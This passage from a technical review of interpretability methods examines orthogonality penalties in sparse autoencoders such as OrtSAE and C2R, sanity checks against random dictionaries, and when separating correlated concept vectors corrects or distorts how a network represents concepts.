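OrtSAE makes such overlaps costly. Its penalty takes each latent's highest cosine with any other latent, squares it, and averages over all latents:

penalty = average over i of ( max over j ≠ i of cos(d_i, d_j) )².

Here d_i is the dictionary vector of latent i. In the example, the penalty is 0 for the orthogonal pair and 0.5 for the absorbed pair. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, a large dictionary does not dilute the penalty on duplicates, unlike in Yeh and colleagues' average over all pairs. Opposite vectors are not penalised, which suits latents whose scores cannot be negative.

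Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every training step would take a lot of computation, so OrtSAE randomly splits them into eight groups of 8,192 at each step and compares latents only within each group. Two similar latents share a group in about one step out of eight, or one out of 64 if there are 64 groups. The penalty becomes less effective with more groups, and the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.10 with four groups to 0.20 with 64.

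Korznikov and colleagues give training times for a version that reduces computation by applying the penalty only at every fifth step, at five times the strength. Training took 361 minutes with eight groups and 340 with 64, compared with 325 for BatchTopK and 373 for Matryoshka, an autoencoder that learns nested dictionaries from general to specific.

The table shows their results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, another model from 2024, again with 70 active latents:

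| Model and autoencoder | Explained variance | Cosine with nearest latent | Composition | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
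| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

The reduction in absorption is the most important gain, and the main test for it uses the first letter of each word as a label, which anyone can check. OrtSAE lowered the absorption rate by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama. The abstract's figure of 65% is for layer 12 of Gemma, where the rate fell by 0.17. Those figures would leave a rate of about 0.09, but the paper's test of different group counts, also at 70 active latents, gives rates of 0.15 to 0.20. The exact size of the reduction at that layer is therefore uncertain. Matryoshka had much less absorption than OrtSAE in both models but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Korznikov and colleagues also object that Matryoshka's smaller dictionaries merge correlated features, a problem known as feature hedging.

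The spurious correlation removal score also relies on labels. It measures how well switching off latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. OrtSAE scored higher than BatchTopK in both models, though only slightly on Gemma, and Matryoshka scored higher still.

The other gains are on measures close to the penalised quantity. The cosine with the nearest latent is the penalty without the square. Composition measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild the dictionary vectors from shared parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to find latents that combine several concepts. But random vectors share no parts either, so a low composition score does not show that the latents are meaningful.

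The claim that OrtSAE finds "9% more distinct features" is based on layer 12, where 9% of OrtSAE's vectors had no cosine above 0.2 with any BatchTopK vector, and 1.5% of BatchTopK's vectors had none above 0.2 with any OrtSAE vector. A meaningless vector would also count as distinct by this measure, because in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions the nearest of 65,536 vectors to a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Two ordinary autoencoders can also differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that some latents have no close counterpart in another training run, although many of these are interpretable.

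The evaluation of OrtSAE's latents used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of human judges. The model wrote a description of each of 1,000 latents and then predicted from the description which texts would activate the latent. Its accuracy was about the same for OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Selected examples look more favourable to OrtSAE. In one, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word and one for royal titles.

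*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the encoder vector of one top-level latent and the decoder vector of another. If the penalty were zero, one top-level latent's contribution to the autoencoder's output would not activate another when that output was encoded again. The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the input before selecting the next. The selected latents are nearly orthogonal to what remains of the input, but the latents in the full dictionary need not be orthogonal to one another.

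### Penalising scores instead of directions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object that OrtSAE acts on dictionary vectors, whereas absorption concerns which latents fire on which inputs. They also want to prevent feature splitting, in which a general concept such as "mathematics" breaks into latents for algebra, geometry and so on. Their method, C2R, uses the scores of similar latents across a batch of inputs.

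Suppose a batch has ten inputs with the general concept from the earlier example, and one of them also has the specific concept. Each latent's norm across the batch is the square root of the sum of its squared scores on the ten inputs.

| Quantity | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 10 + 1 = 11 | 9 + 1.41 = 10.41 |
| Sum of norms across the batch | √10 + 1 = 4.16 | 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 |

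The usual penalty on the sum of scores favours absorption, but a penalty on the norms favours separate latents. C2R applies the norm penalty to each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, weighted by their squared cosine, so that it does not merge unrelated latents.

The advantage depends on how common the specific concept is. If it appears in half of the ten inputs, both solutions have the same sum of norms, and if it appears in more than half, the norms favour absorption. Jin and colleagues derived a more general condition and found that it held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their autoencoders. They report that C2R reduces both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse.

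### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who developed OrtSAE, later questioned most of the measures on which autoencoders do well in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

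Leask and colleagues doubt that autoencoders find a unique and complete set of features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that autoencoders trained on two embedding models recover a growing set of stable features as they get larger. Both could be right if autoencoders reliably find common features and miss many rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some parts random. One version had a fixed random dictionary, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the dictionary vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

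| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas a random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 to the learned direction. Even so, the scores are close enough that a good result on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

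OrtSAE's similar results to BatchTopK on the last three measures are therefore little evidence of the quality of its latents. The random baselines do not directly cast doubt on its lower absorption, because absorption was not one of the four measures. Measuring absorption with a fixed random dictionary, whose vectors are already nearly orthogonal, would show how much of OrtSAE's gain could come from the angles between vectors alone.

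## When separated concepts misrepresent the network

Two concept vectors can overlap because the photographs used to fit them often show both concepts together, or because the network stores the concepts in overlapping directions. Pushing the vectors apart corrects an overlap that comes from the photographs, but if the overlap comes from the network, the separated vectors misrepresent how the network stores the concepts.

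### The same two vectors from different networks

Suppose that the labels for "beard" and "moustache" are each 1 or −1, with both values equally common. An analyst fits each concept vector by taking the covariance of the label with every entry of the activation, which gives the pattern vector described earlier. Write x for the beard label and y for the moustache label, and compare two networks:

- Network A stores the concepts at right angles, so the activation is x × (1, 0) + y × (0, 1). The labels have a correlation of 0.5.
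- Network B stores them in overlapping directions, so the activation is x × (1, 0.5) + y × (0.5, 1). The labels are uncorrelated.

For both networks, the fitted vectors are (1, 0.5) for beards and (0.5, 1) for moustaches, with a cosine of 0.8. Symmetric orthogonalisation replaces them with the nearest orthogonal pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), by turning each vector 26.6 degrees. This recovers the true directions in network A, but in network B the fitted vectors were already correct, so each is now wrong by 26.6 degrees.

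A dissimilarity penalty cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the vectors. Adding a fitting loss, as Erogullari and colleagues do, does not help. The average loss for one concept is |w − v|² plus a constant, where w is the vector being fitted and v is the covariance vector. The constant is 0.75 for network A and 1.25 for network B, but it does not affect which w is best, so the penalised fit returns the same vectors for both networks at any penalty strength.

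Most real cases probably lie between these two. The table adds a case in which both causes are present and another in which they cancel:

| Correlation of labels | Cosine of the network's directions | Cosine of fitted vectors | Error of each fitted vector | Error after orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 26.6° | 0° |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0° | 26.6° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 19.1° | 15.0° |
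| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 26.6° | 26.6° |

In the third row, orthogonalisation separates the vectors too much but still brings them slightly closer to the truth. In the last row, the concepts tend to exclude each other in the data, which exactly hides their overlap in the network. Both fitted vectors are therefore wrong, but the penalty is zero because they are orthogonal.

### Evidence that can tell correction from distortion

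The missing information is the correlation of the labels. If the columns of D are the network's directions, R is the correlation matrix of the labels, and the columns of V are the fitted vectors, then

V = D R, and therefore D = V R⁻¹.

This is the regression on both labels mentioned earlier, and it gives the right answer for both networks. It assumes that the concepts' effects are additive and that no unlabelled concept is correlated with the labelled ones. It also becomes unreliable when the labels nearly coincide. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimates is about ten times that for uncorrelated labels.

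The analyst can get the same result without a matrix by balancing the data, keeping equal numbers of photographs with both concepts, with neither and with each concept alone, and then fitting the vectors again. The cosine falls from 0.8 to 0 for network A but stays at 0.8 for network B, whose labels were balanced from the start. However, balancing beards against moustaches leaves both correlated with being male, so the two vectors may still share a component related to being male.

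An analyst can also add correlations of different strengths to the fitting data without changing the network. In network A, the cosine between the fitted vectors is 0 when the labels are uncorrelated, 0.47 when their correlation is 0.25, and 0.8 when it is 0.5. A cosine that changes in this way comes at least partly from the fitting data. Adding the correlation to the network's training data is a different experiment, because the network itself may then learn overlapping directions.

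Interventions avoid the problem of correlation altogether. If someone edits a photograph to add a beard and changes nothing else, the activation moves by (2, 0) in network A and by (2, 1) in network B. The rewritten restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues are edits of this kind for text. One can also intervene on the activation. In network B,

(1, 0) = 4/3 × (1, 0.5) − 2/3 × (0.5, 1),

so a step along the orthogonalised beard vector adds some beard and removes half as much moustache.

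### Right angles depend on the inner product

The dot product is only one of many possible inner products, and two vectors that are orthogonal under one need not be orthogonal under another. At the last layer of a language model, the network's output does not determine which one to use. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and every token has its own vector γ, called its unembedding. The dot product λ · γ determines how probable the token is. Now multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A:

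(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λ · γ.

All probabilities stay the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, but the angles between the unembeddings change. For example, the right choice of A would turn (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). So two models with identical outputs can differ in whether two concepts are orthogonal at this layer.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose to choose the inner product by meaning. Their causal inner product is zero for any two concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. Park, Choe and Veitch estimate it as

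⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ₂,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings of the whole vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the unembeddings and then taking the ordinary dot product. Since the definition requires freely varying concepts to be orthogonal, finding that they are orthogonal is a test of the estimate. It is not evidence that the network prefers right angles.

Whitening activations instead of unembeddings can remove the information the analyst wants. If the two concepts account for all the variation in the activations, the whitened cosine of the fitted vectors equals the correlation between the labels. This cosine is 0.5 for network A, which stores the concepts at right angles, and 0 for network B, which does not store them at right angles.

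*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, objects that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. In its tests, words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Made-up categories of unrelated objects and random unembeddings from an untrained model gave similar results. The model it examined, Gemma-2B, has 2,048 dimensions, where random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so one would expect a cosine near zero by default.

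*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) extends the argument to other parts of a network. An attention layer compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, by their dot products. Transforming the queries and undoing the change in the keys leaves the output the same, so no fixed inner product gives meaningful angles there. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its result, so it does not rule out meaningful angles there. Yao and colleagues also distinguish a vector added to an activation from a vector used to read a concept off it. The two transform differently when the coordinates change, so comparing them by their cosine requires choosing an inner product.

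The distortion in network B remains even when a change of coordinates alters the angle between the beard and moustache directions. The equation that expresses (1, 0) as a mixture of these directions stays true after multiplication by any matrix A, so the side effect on moustaches doesn't depend on the coordinates.

### Nested concepts

Some concepts include others, as "animal" includes "mammal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the requirement that a step towards "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. "Dog" and "eagle" must then have the same dot product with the animal vector. From this they prove that, in the whitened space,

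animal ⊥ (mammal − animal) and animal ⊥ (mammal − bird).

The animal vector is orthogonal to what distinguishes mammals from other animals, but not to the mammal vector itself.

For example, the vectors animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1) satisfy both conditions. The cosine is 0.89 between "animal" and "mammal" and 0.8 between "mammal" and "bird". Orthogonalising "animal" and "mammal" symmetrically would turn the animal direction into (0.85, −0.53, 0). A word at the mammal vector would then score lower on "animal" than a word at the bird vector (1.18 against 1.70), although both scored 2 on the original direction.

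Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. The remaining words projected onto it about as strongly as predicted, and random words hardly at all. Adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the model's final vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the reptile–mammal change was 1.22, so many individual pairs of words did shift.

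Park and colleagues tested whether the orthogonality reflects meaning by randomly reassigning the unembeddings to words. Parents were still orthogonal to the differences between child and parent, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. They then drew 70% of the words separately for each category, so that the parent's list no longer contained every word in the child's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real unembeddings but was around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This supports their claim that the geometry reflects meaning, although only for a layer they had already whitened.

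Much of the overlap between parent and child also arises simply because the parent category includes the child. The LessWrong critique uses a made-up category "blegg" that consists of the tokens a, b and c. If the three token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and has a cosine of 0.58 with a. (The critique leaves out the factor 1/3, but its example would violate the theorem without it.) Comparing siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" is more informative. In Gemma-2B their vectors were similar, and shuffling the unembeddings removed the similarity.

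Two papers from 2026 qualify the theory. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* attributes the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another. It predicts that successive principal components separate the large branches first and the smaller ones later, and reports this pattern in both simple word embeddings and language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real but does not require exactly orthogonal directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* notes that the earlier method handles only single-token concepts, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth", and uses the intermediate layers instead.

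For sparse autoencoders, Park and colleagues recommend looking for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal", which in the example are (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A separation penalty could help find these vectors, and a dictionary containing them would avoid absorption by using two latents for each mammal. The harm comes from labelling (0, 1, 0) "mammal", because that vector lacks what mammals share with other animals.

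### More concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal vectors. For any larger number N of unit vectors, the Welch bound gives the smallest value that the largest absolute cosine can have:

max |cos| ≥ √( (N − d) / (d (N − 1)) ).

The limit follows from the N × N table of cosines. Its diagonal entries sum to N, and so do its eigenvalues. At most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least N²/d. That sum also equals the sum of all squared cosines in the table. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining entries gives a lower limit for the average squared cosine, which also applies to the largest because the largest is at least the average.

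With 12,288 vectors in 768 dimensions, the bound is √(11,520 / (768 × 12,287)) ≈ 0.035, so at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least that much. The squared penalty of Erogullari and colleagues could not fall below N²/d − N = 184,320. Random vectors would come within about 7% of this minimum, although the worst pair would probably have a cosine of around 0.2. Penalising the sum of squares can therefore reduce the total only slightly below that of random vectors, whereas penalising each vector's similarity to its nearest neighbour can still separate the worst pairs.

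Even overlaps as small as 0.035 add up. If 50 other concepts are active at the same strength as the one being measured, and their overlaps have random signs, they typically change its concept score by 0.035 × √50 ≈ 0.25.

The bound does not explain the overlaps that autoencoders show in practice. For OrtSAE's 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions it is only 0.02, while the average cosine with the nearest latent was 0.11 with the penalty and 0.35 without it. There was room to separate the vectors further, but a network may keep related concepts close together and unrelated ones far apart. A penalty on nearest neighbours works against such an arrangement.

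### Networks trained on correlated factors

Controlled experiments on correlated concepts come mainly from research on disentanglement, where the goal is to train models whose internal numbers each represent one factor, such as the size or colour of an object. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Their training favours numbers that vary independently.

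Träuble and colleagues prove that this preference works against separation when the true factors are correlated. For example, a model that stores foot length and body height as two independent numbers overestimates how often tall people have small feet. A model that mixes the factors can match the data better.

They trained 4,260 models on artificial images in which they had correlated one pair of factors. The table shows how hard it was to separate the correlated pair, averaged over 180 models per entry. Higher scores mean more entanglement. The last column gives the median for the other pairs under strong correlation.

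| Images | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (object size and viewing angle) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites (orientation and position) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (two movements of a robot arm) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation in all three datasets, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D, where one number typically followed the main trend, in which size and angle increase together, and another followed the deviations from that trend.

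The same can happen in network A. The sum and the difference of the beard and moustache labels are uncorrelated, and their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal. These directions satisfy both a penalty on vectors and a penalty on correlated scores, yet each is 45 degrees away from both concepts.

The mixed models retained the information. One of them could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two mixed numbers to the true factors reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels improved it only to 0.15. This repair failed in some settings, such as when a factor like colour had no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better and often separated the factors perfectly, even though the factors were still correlated across the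 pairs. Such pairs are close to interventions, because they show what changes when one factor changes alone. The models and images are much simpler than current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how much today's networks mix correlated concepts.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no model can store correlated factors in independent parts of its activations, even with full supervision. A training objective that demands independence therefore conflicts with correlated labels, as happens in concept whitening. The paper instead proposes conditional independence as the target, which allows the parts to share only what the labels already share.

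### Measuring dependence against the labels

Measures of concept quality need the same correction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, object that disentanglement measures treat every dependence between concepts as a fault. Their oracle impurity score first measures how well each true label predicts every other label, using AUROC. It then measures how well each learned concept predicts the same labels, and compares the two tables:

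impurity = (2 / k) × √(sum of squared differences between the tables),

where k is the number of concepts.

When beard and moustache labels have a correlation of 0.5, each label predicts the other with an AUROC of 0.75. A model's beard and moustache scores have no impurity if each also predicts the other concept with an AUROC of 0.75. If each score predicted the other concept perfectly, both AUROCs would rise to 1 and the impurity would be √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35. If neither score carried any information about the other concept, both AUROCs would fall to 0.5 and the impurity would again be about 0.35, so the measure also counts excessive separation as an error.

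In a test with five artificial concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made small changes to each concept's score that encoded the states of the other four. Impurity rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, while a standard disentanglement measure based on mutual information stayed at 99.9%. They then compared trained models on tasks with independent and with correlated concepts. Concept whitening, which forces scores to be uncorrelated, was at least as impure as methods without concept labels. The concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' search did not individually match the true ones well, but they were purer than those of another concept-discovery method. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the higher purity to the search's coherence and dissimilarity terms. They did not run the search without those terms, so this explanation is a conjecture.

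*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) likewise treats similarity between concepts as informative. It requires the relations between concept vectors to match known relations in the data, to be stable across training runs, and to change when the input changes substantially. The paper reports that models that do well on these measures also show less leakage. This standard suits explanations of the data, but an explanation that matches the data can still misrepresent the network, as the tilted vectors of network A show.

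Concept vectors can be a poor match for what is in an image, as Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) show in a benchmark, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They fitted vectors for 112 concepts, such as "white throat", to a bird classifier and trained a linear layer to predict the species from the concept scores. The concept that contributed most to a prediction was present in 49.3% of the test images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. Some absent concepts may still have been valid evidence, because a negative score multiplied by a negative weight also supports a class.

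The same explanation does not apply to the results on location. For each image, Aysel and colleagues marked the twelfth of the area where the concept was most active and checked whether it contained the centre of the right body part. It did for 13.3% of the top concepts, compared with 8.3% for a region placed at random. With half of the image marked, the figure was 59%. They attribute the results partly to natural correlations between concepts, since a vector for "hooves" may respond to other features of hoofed animals. But they did not vary the correlations or test vectors fitted with a separation penalty, so the benchmark cannot show whether separation would help.

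### Separation for the sake of intervention

Defenders of separation can reply that a concept vector can be useful without mirroring the network's encoding. Träuble and colleagues suggest that a good model should be able to imagine someone's foot length changing independently of their height, even if it has seen only data in which the two go together. Separate factors also remain meaningful when the correlation changes, and they help keep a protected attribute such as sex out of a decision. The timestamp experiment supports this reply, because the separated vector removed a shortcut with less damage to clean photographs.

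Intervention, however, requires changing one concept without changing the others, which is possible even when the concept vectors are not at right angles. In network B, removing the component along the orthogonalised beard vector (1, 0) leaves the activation (0, 0.5x + y), in which beard still has half the weight of moustache. Removing only the beard takes two different vectors, one to measure it and one to subtract it. The dot product of the activation with (4/3, −2/3) is x, and subtracting x × (1, 0.5) leaves only the moustache. The corresponding vector for measuring moustaches is (−2/3, 4/3). The cosine is −0.8 between the two measuring vectors and 0.8 between the two vectors for changing the concepts.

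Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested directly whether purer concepts make interventions safer. They trained two concept bottleneck models with similar accuracy and replaced some of the predicted concepts with their true values. This raised the accuracy of the model with purer concepts and considerably lowered that of the second model. Because they had to intervene differently on the two models, they repeated the test with two models of the second type that differed only in the size of the final classifier. Again, the interventions lowered the accuracy of the model with less pure concepts. The factors in these images were independent, so the purest possible concepts were also fully separated. When factors are correlated, the purest concepts are not fully separated, and the experiment does not show whether purity or separation makes interventions safer in that case.
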